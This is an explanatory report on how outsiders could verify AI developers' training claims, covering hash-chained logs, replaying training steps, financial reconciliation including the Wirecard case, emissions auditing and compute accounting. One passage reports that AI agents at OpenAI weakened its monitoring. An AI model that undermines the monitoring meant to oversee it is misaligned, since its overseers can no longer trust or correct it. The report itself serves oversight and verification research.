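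Protecting a whole log takes four steps:

1. The logging software hashes the first entry.
2. It adds the resulting code to the second entry and hashes the two together, and does the same for every later entry.
3. At fixed times it sends the newest code to someone outside the company, such as the auditor.
4. At the audit, the auditor recalculates the chain from the entries and compares the result with the deposited code.

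A toy version shows how an early edit affects every later code. The three periods in the example are 120 hours of training, 4 hours idle and 216 hours of training. Each code is the remainder after multiplying the previous code by 10, adding the period's hours and dividing by 97. Starting from zero, the codes are 23, 40 and 34, and the developer deposits 34. If someone later cuts the first period to 48 hours, the codes become 48, 96 and 12, and the last no longer matches the deposited code. This toy rule is easy to get around, since 217 hours would give the same first code as 120. Real hash functions are designed to make such matches infeasible to find.

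The deposit in step 3 is essential because someone who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recalculate every code after it. A chain that never leaves the company therefore gives an outsider no protection. Entries made since the last deposit can still be rewritten, but daily deposits limit these to at most a day's worth.

An outsider could guess a short log entry, such as a number of GPUs, by hashing every plausible number until one matched the deposited code. To prevent this, the software adds a long random string to the entry before hashing it. An auditor may also want to check one entry without seeing the others. For this, the software can hash the entries in pairs, then hash the resulting codes in pairs, and so on until a single code remains (a Merkle tree). In a log of a million entries, the auditor then needs only about 20 other codes to check that a given entry is in the log.

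The same technique can link the stages of a model's life. *Atlas* (2025) is a framework for tracing models from data preparation to deployment. Each stage has a signed record that includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, and the software sends these signed records to a log that verifiers can read.

Hashing slows training more when there is more data to hash. Xia and colleagues studied fine-tuning an existing model with a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Hashing and saving their records added less than 1 percent to the time per step. Donaghy and colleagues hashed the full state of their model at every step, which cut training speed by 22 percent. They expect to recover most of that speed by hashing on the GPUs.

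### What an unchanged record leaves open

A matching code shows that nobody has changed the entries since the deposit, but not that 512 GPUs ran for 120 hours. If an engineer had entered 48 hours at the start, the chain would have been equally valid, just as a company's books can still balance with an invented invoice in them. Xia and colleagues note that sealing the records in their own system prevents later edits but does not make the records accurate.

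The chain also cannot show whether the log is complete. If the developer never logs run 18, the chain remains unbroken. Numbering runs consecutively helps only if the cluster blocks any job without a number.

According to *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for tracing the evidence behind AI-assisted work, a reviewer wants to see the evidence for one conclusion, in order, with assurance that the record was not changed. A hash chain can provide that. A financial auditor would also ask whether the evidence was genuine when it entered the file.

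Still, an unchangeable record makes lying harder, because the developer has to decide what to lie about early. A company that deposits its data list before training cannot quietly drop a source from the list when the publisher sues two years later. To hide the source, it would have had to foresee the lawsuit and falsify the list at the start, along with any other records that refer to the same files.

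Who writes the entries largely determines whether they are true when made. Developers usually write their own model cards, the summaries published alongside many models, and *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman et al., 2026) describes these as self-declared statements rather than verifiable evidence. In the paper's prototype, customers upload data, a starting model and settings to a separate platform, which runs the training, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the record. Customers cannot run their own code, because that would let them tamper with the record. So far the platform handles only standard classification and regression tasks on tables and images.

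Such restrictions would be hard to impose on a large developer, which writes its own training code and may own its cluster, in which case it is both the platform and the customer. The developer could separate its logging team from its research team. Chips that measure their own use could eventually supply a record that neither team writes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explores this idea.

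AI agents complicate this separation because they now do much of the engineering at leading developers and may have access to the code that writes the log. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its monitoring. A developer that wants outsiders to trust its logs would therefore have to deny write access to both the researchers and the agents whose work the logs record.

### Checking a run by repeating part of it

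A verifier can test a training log by rerunning part of the training. If running the declared code on the declared data from one checkpoint produces the next, that is good evidence that the developer trained as it said during that stretch. In this respect, training records are easier to check than ledgers, because a financial auditor can recalculate totals but cannot repeat the transactions behind them.

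*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for settling disputes over stolen models and checking work done on untrusted machines. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the settings, the data used in each step and hashes of that data. The verifier first checks that the starting weights look random or come with a proof of their own. For each pass through the data, the verifier then reruns the intervals in which the weights changed most, since faked progress would probably show up as a large jump. The proof passes if the results are close enough to the recorded checkpoints.

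The verifier has to accept a close match because the same calculation on a GPU does not always give the same result. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and the resulting rounding differences grow as training continues.

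Jia and colleagues measured this growth with a small image classifier trained for 78,000 steps. They expressed the error as a percentage of the distance between the weights of two independently trained models. When they repeated a single step, the error was about 0.1 percent. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order, it was more than 95 percent on the two most common measures of distance, so the copy was almost as different from the original as an unrelated model. Software settings meant to remove randomness brought the error below 60 percent, but they slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. A verifier therefore has to check a run in short stretches.

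Shorter intervals between checkpoints require more storage. In this experiment, one pass through the data took 390 steps. A trainer who saves one checkpoint per pass needs no more storage than usual, but a verifier who wants to check one interval in every pass must repeat the entire run. With a checkpoint every 12 steps, the same verifier repeats only 3 percent of the run, but the trainer stores about 32 times as many checkpoints. The extra storage hardly matters for a small image classifier, but a full checkpoint of a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 1.2 terabytes, assuming 12 bytes per parameter for the weights and the running averages, so a thousand of them would fill 1.2 petabytes.

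Jia and colleagues argued that faking a proof would take at least as much computing as honest training. Other researchers later found weaknesses in the scheme. It is also a poor fit for regulators, who may face a large developer willing to pay for extra computing to hide its training data.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this case. The developer gives the verifier the data, settings and checkpoints, which *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls a training transcript. The declared training must actually produce the declared checkpoints ("faithfulness"), and the developer must be unable to find a different dataset that would also produce the same model ("uniqueness"). A transcript can easily be faithful without being unique. For example, a developer could declare that its "random" starting weights happened to be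 those of the finished model.

The developer has to calculate the run's random seed from hashes of all the training data, and the seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single document changes the seed and the whole run, so a developer cannot work backwards from a finished model to a harmless-looking dataset.

Choi and colleagues check faithfulness mostly without retraining. They found that a model does unusually well on text it has just seen, and that this advantage then fades. The verifier can therefore test whether the model improved on a sample of each segment's declared text during that segment. With a 1 percent sample, the checks use about 1.3 percent of the original training compute, plus the compute needed to rerun any segment that looks suspicious.

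They tested the method on a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. The test could distinguish an honest segment from one in which the model had skipped as little as 5 percent of the declared data. It cannot detect extra data that the developer did not declare, because the verifier does not know which text to test. Rerunning a segment did reveal the additions they tried, which were either 50 percent more of the same kind of text or 5 percent of computer code, but smaller additions could be missed, so the method cannot yet detect copyright violations.

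The protocol also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts become training data and the developer has nothing to hash in advance. Reinforcement learning is now a large part of post-training, so the protocol suits pre-training much better.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) extends the approach to other computing work, including running finished models, and adds constraints that a declaration must meet. For example, any model in large-scale use must have a declared training history. This helps a verifier check whether declarations are complete, because a model that is serving customers without a declared training run is evidence that the developer left something out.

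### Exact replay and its cost

Accepting approximate matches lets a dishonest trainer make small deviations, which can add up. Two projects from 2026 try to make replay exact instead.

Donaghy and colleagues made their training run repeatable bit for bit, even on different kinds of hardware. Their software performs every addition in a fixed order, and the order of the data depends only on the seed and the list of files, so a single machine can work through the batches that 48 GPUs originally shared. They published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can rerun a step on an ordinary processor, a consumer GPU or an Apple computer and check that the result is identical. Repeating the whole run on one such machine isn't feasible, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps. The assurance this provides depends on how many volunteers take part.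 They also have to rely on Gensyn's proprietary library for the arithmetic.

The company says the process takes about five times as long as optimised training. That comparison leaves out the hashing, and at the speed of the actual run the ratio is closer to seven. If a factor of five applied to DeepSeek V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours, the extra 11 million hours would cost $22 million at $2 an hour. A large developer could afford that but would probably object more to waiting five times as long for the model.

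Xia and colleagues get exact results with less overhead by requiring the auditor to use the same chip type and software as the trainer. Their method slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13 to 50 percent, depending on text length. All 2,100 steps they reran, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, matched exactly.

Xia and colleagues designed their audit for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model. Before training, the two sides agree on the data and settings. The provider hashes a record of every step, saves full checkpoints and seals the log when the run ends. The steps the auditor will rerun are drawn at random only after the log is sealed, because a provider who knew the selection in advance could do just those steps honestly. In a trial run of 100 steps, the researchers planted three violations and drew ten steps at random. The auditor found a violation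 at the eighth step it checked, where the recorded size of an update was zero but the rerun produced 0.085. The check took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

Random checks work poorly against rare violations. If an auditor draws s steps from a run of N steps, of which k are false, the chance of drawing at least one false step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. For ten draws from 200 steps, the chance is 5 percent with one false step, 23 percent with five and 41 percent with ten. The auditor does somewhat better in practice, because each rerun starts at the preceding checkpoint and passes through other steps on the way. With a checkpoint every five steps, ten draws have a 55 percent chance of covering at least one of five false steps in the experiment.

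Xia and colleagues also tried directing the draws toward steps with unusual readings. An auditor needs 74 random draws to have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of five false steps. Directing the draws reduced this number to 19 when the provider had used the wrong learning rate, but raised it to 92 in two of three runs when the provider had skipped updates. These numbers apply to an auditor who knows how many steps are false and how unusual they look. A real auditor would not know this, and would have to rely on readings that come from the provider.

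*OVIG* (2026) combines a similar random audit with a financial penalty. The provider is paid only if every sampled part passes, so even a fairly small chance of detection would give a dishonest provider reason to worry.

All these tests are small compared with the training of current models. Gensyn's model has about a thousandth of the parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the 14-billion-parameter test covered only 300 steps of fine-tuning. Exact replay is possible, but nobody has shown that it is practical for a leading developer's largest runs.

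### Keeping the secrets

Rerunning part of a training run normally requires the code, the data and the weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues assume the developer trusts the verifier with these, and suggest that the two could check the run in a secure cluster disconnected from the internet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider rival states checking each other's runs in a data centre that both trust, and call this "a tall order". An auditor and a developer in the same country should find it easier, because confidentiality agreements between them are enforceable. But if someone stole the weights from the auditor, the courts might be unable to undo the damage.

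In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a program running alongside the training writes a signed chain of hashes that covers the data and the model's state before and after each update. The program also reruns randomly chosen steps. An outsider receives only the chain, and can use it to check whether a particular text was in the training data without learning how the developer trained the model. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training with this program took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory.

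In exchange, the outsider has to trust a program that runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the trainer cannot forge, copy or alter it. They call this an engineering assumption, and it is hard to satisfy when the trainer is a large developer with skilled engineers and physical control of the hardware. They also describe a slower version that replaces the assumption with cryptographic proofs.

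Even an exact replay of every step would cover only the runs the developer declared. An undeclared run on other chips would not show up in the declared run's log, hashes or checkpoints. To find it, a verifier would have to know how much computing the developer's chips did in total.

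## Reconciliation and the conditions it needs

If a verifier knew the total, an undeclared run would show up as a shortfall in the sum of the declared runs. Accountants find omissions in much the same way, by reconciliation. They compare two separately kept records of the same thing and explain every difference until the figures match. This is probably the most useful check that AI verification could borrow from finance, but it depends on conditions that a bank account meets and many other records do not.

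### A bank account with two balances

Penn State's *Bank Reconciliation* uses the example of a fictional company, Feeter Plumbing, whose account balance at the end of July is $32,760 in its own books and $77,040 in its bank's records. The company's accountant adjusts both balances.

| Item | Bank's record | Feeter's books |
|---|---|---|
| Balance on 31 July | $77,040 | $32,760 |
| Deposit Feeter made after hours | +$34,300 | |
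| Two cheques the recipients have not cashed | −$19,620 | |
| Another customer's cheque, charged to Feeter by mistake | +$320 | |
| Card payments the bank collected | | +$60,000 |
| Interest | | +$1,800 |
| A customer's cheque that bounced | | −$2,200 |
| A $2,000 cheque that Feeter entered as $1,760 | | −$240 |
| Bank fees | | −$80 |
| Adjusted balance | $92,040 | $92,040 |

Neither original balance was right. The late deposit and the uncashed cheques are timing differences that the bank will record in August. Feeter did not yet know about the card payments, interest, fees and bounced cheque. The remaining two items are mistakes, one by Feeter and one by the bank, and Feeter could find them only by comparing both records.

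Other checks on the same account would find less. Recalculation would confirm that Feeter's ledger adds up to $32,760, but it would not reveal that the balance is $59,280 too low. Tracing follows one event from its source document into the ledger, so an auditor who traced the $2,000 cheque would find the $240 error but learn nothing about the other items.

A consistency check tests only whether a figure is plausible given another, for example whether July's balance resembles June's. Auditors call such checks analytical procedures and use them to decide where to look harder. A missing $60,000 would probably stand out, but an $80 fee would not, because the auditor has to allow for ordinary variation. A reconciliation, by contrast, is unfinished until every difference is explained, even one of $80.

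### What makes the comparison work

Both of Feeter's records are in dollars. If one were in euros, the accountant could convert it at a published exchange rate. When records have no common unit and someone has to estimate the conversion, a reconciliation becomes a consistency check. Suppose a delivery company compares the fuel it bought with the distance its trucks drove. At 30 litres per 100 kilometres, a million kilometres should take 300,000 litres, but if the true rate could be 10 percent higher or lower, a driver could steal 20,000 litres and the total would still look plausible.

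The account also has a total that must balance. The opening balance plus everything paid in, minus everything paid out, equals the closing balance, so any omission leaves a gap of the same size. Without such a total, someone comparing two lists can check every item that appears on either list but won't notice an item missing from both. However, two errors of the same size can cancel out in the total. The total also covers only this account, which would still reconcile if Feeter had a second account that its auditor didn't know about.

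Agreement between the records is good evidence because the bank and Feeter have opposing interests. The bank owes Feeter the balance, so the bank loses if the figure is too high and Feeter loses if it is too low. Either way, one of them has a reason to object. Separate records kept by two departments of the same company will catch mistakes, but not a false figure ordered by their common boss. Segregation of duties is a weaker, internal version of this principle, and AccountingCoach recommends extending it to whoever prepares the reconciliation.

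The last condition is a settlement date after which entries stop changing. Suppose a bookkeeper steals $5,000 from the account in July and invents a $5,000 deposit "in transit" to cover the gap. The two balances will agree on 31 July. The theft is discovered in August, when the deposit doesn't arrive. If deposits could stay in transit indefinitely, or if either party could change July's entries later, the bookkeeper would always have an explanation that nobody could test.

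### Wirecard's escrow accounts

Wirecard, a German payments company worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018, shows that records can agree even when one of them is false. In countries where Wirecard had no licence, partner companies were said to process card payments for it and to pay most of what they owed it into escrow accounts, where a trustee in Singapore held the money as security against losses. The reported balances were in euros and matched Wirecard's books, and the trustee confirmed them at the end of every quarter.

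After the *Financial Times* reported suspicions that Wirecard had invented revenue, the company's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. According to KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), Wirecard's bookkeepers waited for the trustee's quarterly letter, which gave only a balance, and adjusted the ledger to that balance in a single entry instead of recording individual payments into escrow. KPMG found no discrepancies between the ledger and the letters, which was to be expected because the bookkeepers had copied the balances from the letters.

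The arithmetic was also mostly sound. KPMG could at least partly check the partners' statements against their contracts for about 75 percent of the revenue in question. It found net errors of €14 million, which had understated Wirecard's income.

KPMG could not get a statement from the bank where the trustee supposedly kept the money. The trustee had ended the relationship in late 2019 and no longer answered. The trustee's letters were the only evidence for about €1 billion of payments from 2016 to 2018. KPMG verified another €85 million on bank statements, but these came from Wirecard Bank, a Wirecard subsidiary. KPMG concluded that it could not say whether the revenue existed.

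By then a new trustee had supposedly moved the money to two other banks. KPMG compared copies of account statements from one of them with scans of its balance confirmations, and found that each confirmed balance was €1,000 lower than the statement showed. KPMG was told that the trustee had paid in €1,000 of its own money to open each account. Reconciliation is meant to find and explain differences like this. An employee at a branch of the other bank told KPMG in person that the money was there for Wirecard. KPMG still withheld judgement on the confirmations, because neither bank had yet sent it one directly.

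Seven weeks later the accounts turned out not to exist. Philstar (2020) reported that the two banks told Wirecard's auditor, EY, that they could not match the account numbers to any account, and that two Philippine banks publicly denied that Wirecard was a client. Wirecard then acknowledged a "prevailing likelihood" that €1.9 billion did not exist, according to Accountancy Age's *EY's Wirecard audit exposes potential fraud* (2020). Fortune (2020) reported that the Singapore bank OCBC, which was supposed to have held the money earlier, said neither Wirecard nor its trustee had ever had an escrow account there.

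Between 2016 and 2018, a director of the trustee company Citadelle issued 13 false confirmation letters covering more than €1.1 billion, according to Singapore Police Force's *Two individuals convicted and sentenced for falsification of accounts* (2026). Singapore Law Watch's *Briton sentenced to jail in January over Wirecard linked offences* reports that he received a ten-year sentence and planned to appeal. In the Munich trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, the presiding judge said in September 2026 that the court had found no indication that the partner business existed, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Milliardenbetrug*. Braun denies guilt, and the verdict is due on 14 January, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

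The independence of the second record was the only one of the four conditions that clearly failed. The trustee was formally an outside party, but it had much less at stake than a bank. A bank that confirms a €1 billion deposit owes someone that money, while a local accounting firm that falsely confirms the same deposit at a bank loses little unless it is caught. A checker therefore has to ask both whether the second record comes from outside and what the party providing it would lose by confirming falsely.

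How evidence reaches the auditor also matters. PCAOB rules, which did not govern this audit, treat evidence that auditors obtain directly as more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. A trustee's letter about a bank's records is indirect evidence even if the trustee sends it straight to the auditor. EY could have asked the bank directly, which is inexpensive and routine. Germany's audit regulator found EY's work grossly negligent and imposed a €500,000 penalty and a two-year ban on taking on listed clients, according to The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024). EY dropped its appeal but said it did not agree with all the findings.

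### Greenhouse-gas emissions

Wirecard's missing money was at least something that a bank could have counted. Companies also publish audited figures for things that nobody counts, and greenhouse-gas emissions are perhaps the closest precedent for AI. A company rarely measures the gas itself. It estimates:

emissions = activity data × emission factor.

Activity data describe what the company did, such as how much fuel it burned, and the emission factor is the amount of gas released per unit of that activity. A company that burns 100,000 litres of diesel, at about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide (CO₂) per litre, reports about 270 tonnes.

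Emissions from a company's own fuel and processes are called Scope 1, and those from the energy it buys, mainly electricity, are Scope 2. Scope 3 covers the rest of the supply chain, from the production of raw materials to the customer's use of the product. For Scope 3, companies often multiply their spending by an industry average for emissions per dollar. At 0.8 kilograms per dollar, $1 million of steel parts comes to 800 tonnes. If the buyer negotiates a 10 percent discount on the same parts, the estimate falls to 720 tonnes, although the steelworks emits as much as before.

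The two inputs can differ greatly in quality. If their errors are independent, the percentage uncertainty of the product is roughly

u = √(u_a² + u_f²),

where u_a is the uncertainty of the activity data and u_f that of the factor. Suppose the diesel invoices are accurate to 1 percent and the factor to 2 percent. The result is then accurate to about 2.2 percent. For the steel parts, the invoices may be just as good, but if the industry average could be off by 40 percent, so could the result. An auditor who checked every invoice would make almost no difference to it.

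Emissions also have no known total that the records must match. Letmathe (2026), in *Verifiable Carbon Accounting*, shows this with a maker of aluminium cans. The company buys aluminium and natural gas whose production caused 1,500 kilograms of CO₂ emissions, and burning the gas adds 3,000. It should record 4,500 kilograms against the finished cans. If it leaves out the 3,000 kilograms, the carbon accounts show only 1,500, but both sides still balance. Omitting an invoice from double-entry financial accounts has the same effect, but the supplier will eventually ask for payment. Nobody bills the company for the CO₂ it emits, and an auditor cannot measure the gas later because it has dispersed into the atmosphere.

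Letmathe proposes to create the missing balance by recording the carbon in materials before they burn. The gas in the example contains enough carbon to produce 3,000 kilograms of CO₂. If the company records no emissions, its books must still show the unburned gas in stock, and an auditor can check the tank. The gas supplier's invoices then serve as the second record. The method works because burning does not destroy carbon atoms. But the can maker still has to trust its supplier's figure for the other 1,500 kilograms.

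Supply-chain emissions figures are also weak because the buyer and seller usually both want them to be low. A supplier that understates its emissions makes its customer look better too, so the customer has little reason to complain. With an invoice price, the seller wants a high figure and the buyer a low one, so each has a reason to challenge an error that favours the other. Reconciling two companies' emissions figures would therefore give much less assurance than reconciling Feeter's records with its bank's, even though the two companies keep separate records.

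Unlike a settled payment, an emissions figure can also change later even though nobody made a mistake. In 2026, for example, a company may recalculate its 2022 emissions because it has adopted a better method or newer emission factors.

### What assurance adds to an estimate

Auditors check emissions figures anyway. Their main international standard for this has been ISAE 3410, which covers only greenhouse-gas statements. ISSA 5000, which covers sustainability reporting in general, takes effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

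Under both standards, an auditor can give reasonable assurance, as in a financial audit, or limited assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor relies more on questioning staff and checking consistency, and states only that nothing came to light suggesting a material error. Most companies obtain limited assurance. ISAE 3410 also requires the auditor's report to state that the quantities are inherently uncertain, which would surprise readers of ordinary audit opinions.

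Some evidence suggests that even this kind of checking helps. *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting* (Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon, 2024) found that companies with assurance report a carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) 9.5 percent higher on average than their peers, and later reduce it by 3.3 percent. According to MIT Sloan, the data cover 2016 to 2021 and come from a set of 30,000 large companies. One explanation is that auditors find emissions that companies without assurance leave out. If so, investors who take reported figures at face value will penalise the more honest companies. But companies choose whether to obtain assurance, and those that do may emit more.

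*Carbon Accounting Quality* deals with this objection better. It found that assurance was associated with fewer omissions, but only in the scopes the auditor had covered. A generally more conscientious company would presumably do better in all of them. The study also found that, in three EU countries that made assurance compulsory for non-financial reports, the same companies' figures were of higher quality after the change than before.

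Corrections are harder to interpret. Letmathe cites research showing that companies often correct their Scope 1 emissions figures, which should be the easiest to get right. The companies may have prepared the original figures carelessly, or somebody may have started checking them.

It seems that auditors can usefully check an estimate, but they have to treat its parts differently. They can reconcile the amount of diesel with the fuel supplier's invoices, but they have nothing to reconcile the emission factor with, so they can only judge whether the company took it from an accepted source and applied it to the right activity. Similarly, the PCAOB's rules for figures prepared by a company's specialist have the auditor test the accuracy and completeness of the company's data, but evaluate whether the assumptions are reasonable and the methods appropriate.

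An auditor's approval therefore means roughly that the figures were calculated according to the rules, and its usefulness depends on who wrote the rules. If companies can choose their own emission factors, two of them could report very different emissions for the same activity and both pass. If an outside body sets the factors, the figures may all be somewhat wrong, but they are comparable, and a company cannot improve its result by picking a more convenient factor.

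### Questions for an AI record

The bank account, Wirecard and the emissions figures suggest six questions to ask about any record that an AI developer offers as evidence:

1. Are both records in the same unit, or does the comparison depend on a conversion that somebody estimated?
2. Is there a total that the entries must add up to, and does it cover every place where the activity could have happened?
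3. Who keeps the second record, and what would it cost them to confirm a false figure?
4. Does the checker get the second record directly from whoever keeps it, and did the developer compile its own record independently?
5. When do the entries stop changing, and what later event would expose an invented explanation for a difference?
6. Which parts of the figure are estimates, and who chose the method?

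## Compute accounting: matching declared use to total capacity

Computing power is probably the easiest of an AI developer's inputs to reconcile. A training dataset is small enough to copy and move unnoticed, but large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips, which fill buildings and draw megawatts of electricity. Each chip has a maximum speed, which limits how much work a set of chips can do in a given time. If a developer declares everything it ran, the declared work should add up to what the chips did.

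Researchers call this comparison compute accounting, although the term did not originally mean a reconciliation. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage and colleagues (2020) recommended that at least one AI lab measure the computing behind a single project as fully as it could, and report whether others could do the same. They pointed out that an auditor might then notice that a company had more computing power than it reported using. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud providers estimate how much computing each customer used on a cluster. Such an estimate sets an upper bound on the size of any single run, whatever the customer was doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds the comparison. The verifier measures total use and checks that declared uses account for a high share of it, ideally all, much as a bookkeeper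 reconciles expense reports with a bank statement.

Reconciling declared compute use with total capacity can support a negative claim, which a log alone cannot. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a developer that wants to prove it has not trained a model above a certain size. The developer would provide verified records of all its workloads and show that none of them was part of training such a model and that together they use up the full capacity of its data centres.

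### Both sides of the account

The comparison rests on one equation:

chips × peak speed × time × utilisation = declared uses + unexplained remainder.

The left side is the number of operations the chips performed, in FLOP. The unexplained remainder on the right may consist of measurement error, forgotten experiments or a run that the developer wants to hide. The arithmetic doesn't show which of these are present, but it puts an upper limit on how large a hidden run could be.

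The verifier can estimate the compute used in a declared training run with the same approximation as before, 6 × parameters × tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, derives the 6 from the two passes of a training step. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and makes a prediction, using each active parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the software works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, which takes about twice as much work, or 4 FLOP.

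The formula leaves out some operations, mainly those that relate the tokens of a text to one another. The number of these operations grows with the length of the text, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 percent.

Repeated operations cause a larger discrepancy. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but memory is scarce, so developers often delete some of these results and recalculate them when needed, which is called recomputation. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform 8 FLOP per parameter and token instead of 6, without improving the trained model.

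Engineers measure utilisation in two ways. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts each necessary operation once, while hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) also counts repeated operations. With full recomputation, an HFU of 40 percent corresponds to an MFU of 30 percent. A verifier who uses one measure for the total and the other for the declared run may find a false gap or miss a real one.

### A worked example

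Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is close to that of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The chips run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and sensors show an average utilisation of 40 percent, including repeats. The chips have performed

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The developer declares a single training run of a 200-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The verifier wants to know whether the chips could also have completed an undeclared run above 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

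| | Repeats not credited | Full recomputation credited |
|---|---|---|
| Measured total | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Declared run | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Unexplained remainder | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Room for a hidden run above 10²⁵? | Yes | No |

The chips, sensors and declared model are the same in both columns, so whether the verifier can exclude a hidden run depends only on the counting rule. A verifier should not accept without checking that the developer recomputed everything, because that claim accounts for an extra 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which a developer that had stored its intermediate results could have spent on something else. The verifier could check the claim by replaying a short stretch of the run and counting the operations the declared code performs.

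The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small percentage error in either one can change it substantially. If the chips did 10 percent more work than the sensors showed, the remainder in the right-hand column rises from 0.7 × 10²⁵ to just over 10²⁵, and the verifier can no longer exclude a hidden run. To exclude one, the measured total must be no more than about 9 percent too low.

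A fixed threshold makes larger developers harder to check. According to Erben and colleagues, xAI's Memphis cluster reached 100,000 H100 chips in July 2024. The same calculation gives 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a cluster of that size, so a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be about 3 percent of the total. The verifier would have to account for about 97 percent of the total, with a measurement error well below 3 percent.

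### If the utilisation is unknown

The example took utilisation as given, but it is the hardest to establish of the four quantities on the left side. It can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the workload, hardware and software, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Erben and colleagues give a typical MFU of 20 to 60 percent for training language models. A verifier who knew only the number of chips, their speed and the time could say that the chips performed at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if the verifier assumed that utilisation was at most 60 percent, the chips could have performed two hidden runs above the threshold.

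*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways to deal with this. One is to compare chip-hours instead of operations. The 10,000 chips were available for 21.6 million chip-hours. To avoid crediting the declared run with too many of them, the verifier assumes that the developer trained efficiently, say at an MFU of 50 percent, which developers commonly achieve. The declared run then explains 10 million chip-hours. But if the developer achieved only 30 percent, the run took 16.7 million, and an honest company cannot account for 6.7 million chip-hours that it spent on the declared run. The paper suggests that the verifier could help such a company become more efficient, perhaps with compensation.

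Another way is to estimate the chips' operations from physical measurements, such as power, and agree in advance how many repeats the developer may claim for each necessary operation. The table above shows allowances of zero and one-third. A smaller allowance leaves less room for cheating, but it forces developers to store more intermediate results, which makes training slower or more expensive.

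The verifier can also check power use directly. If training a certain model produces a recognisable pattern of power use, the verifier can count the chip-hours that show the pattern and investigate the rest. This avoids converting power into operations, but a developer might find a way to finish the declared work in fewer hours and reproduce the pattern in the hours it saved, while using them for undeclared work.

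### Five kinds of independent measurement

A total built from the developer's own utilisation reports is not a second record, so the verifier needs other measurements.

| Measurement | What it provides | Accuracy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Number of chips and their maximum capacity | High for chips that inspectors can see, but no information on use | Available now, with access to the site |
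| Cloud records | Chip-hours for each customer, sometimes utilisation | High for hours, but only an upper limit for operations | Providers already keep them |
| Power sensors | Whether chips are busy, and possibly with what | About 5 percent for chips' own power readings, with further error in converting power to FLOP | Meters exist, but methods of analysis are experimental |
| Network sensors | Data exchanged between chips | Not yet established | Needs new equipment and methods |
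| Signed chip readings | Operations counted on the chip itself | Potentially the highest | Needs more secure chips |

**Chip inventories.** Inspectors could start counting chips immediately and install cameras to ensure that the chips stay in place, according to Scher and Thiergart. The count must then be multiplied by the chips' peak speed, which depends on the number format used in training. Halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed. If the developer in the example had trained in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, the same 40 percent utilisation would mean 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest number format when a chip handles several at once, which may overstate the total but will not hide any compute.

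**Cloud records.** Cloud providers already record which machines each customer rents and for how long, for billing. Heim and colleagues consider these records very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. The provider and customer also have opposing interests, as Feeter Plumbing and its bank did, unless they belong to the same group.

Billing records show how many chip-hours a customer bought, but not how many operations the chips performed, since the customer pays for a reserved chip even when it is idle. Many providers also monitor power, network traffic and sometimes chip utilisation to maintain their clusters. Customers could alter their workloads to distort these measurements, though Heim and colleagues expect that this would usually slow the work down. The provider normally cannot see the customer's code or data, so it can report the size of a job much more reliably than its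 purpose.

A working chip draws much more power than an idle one, but its power use depends on the type of arithmetic, the amount of data moved to and from memory, the clock speed and the temperature, as well as the number of operations. Converting energy into FLOP therefore requires an estimated factor, much like the emission factor used to convert litres of diesel into CO2.

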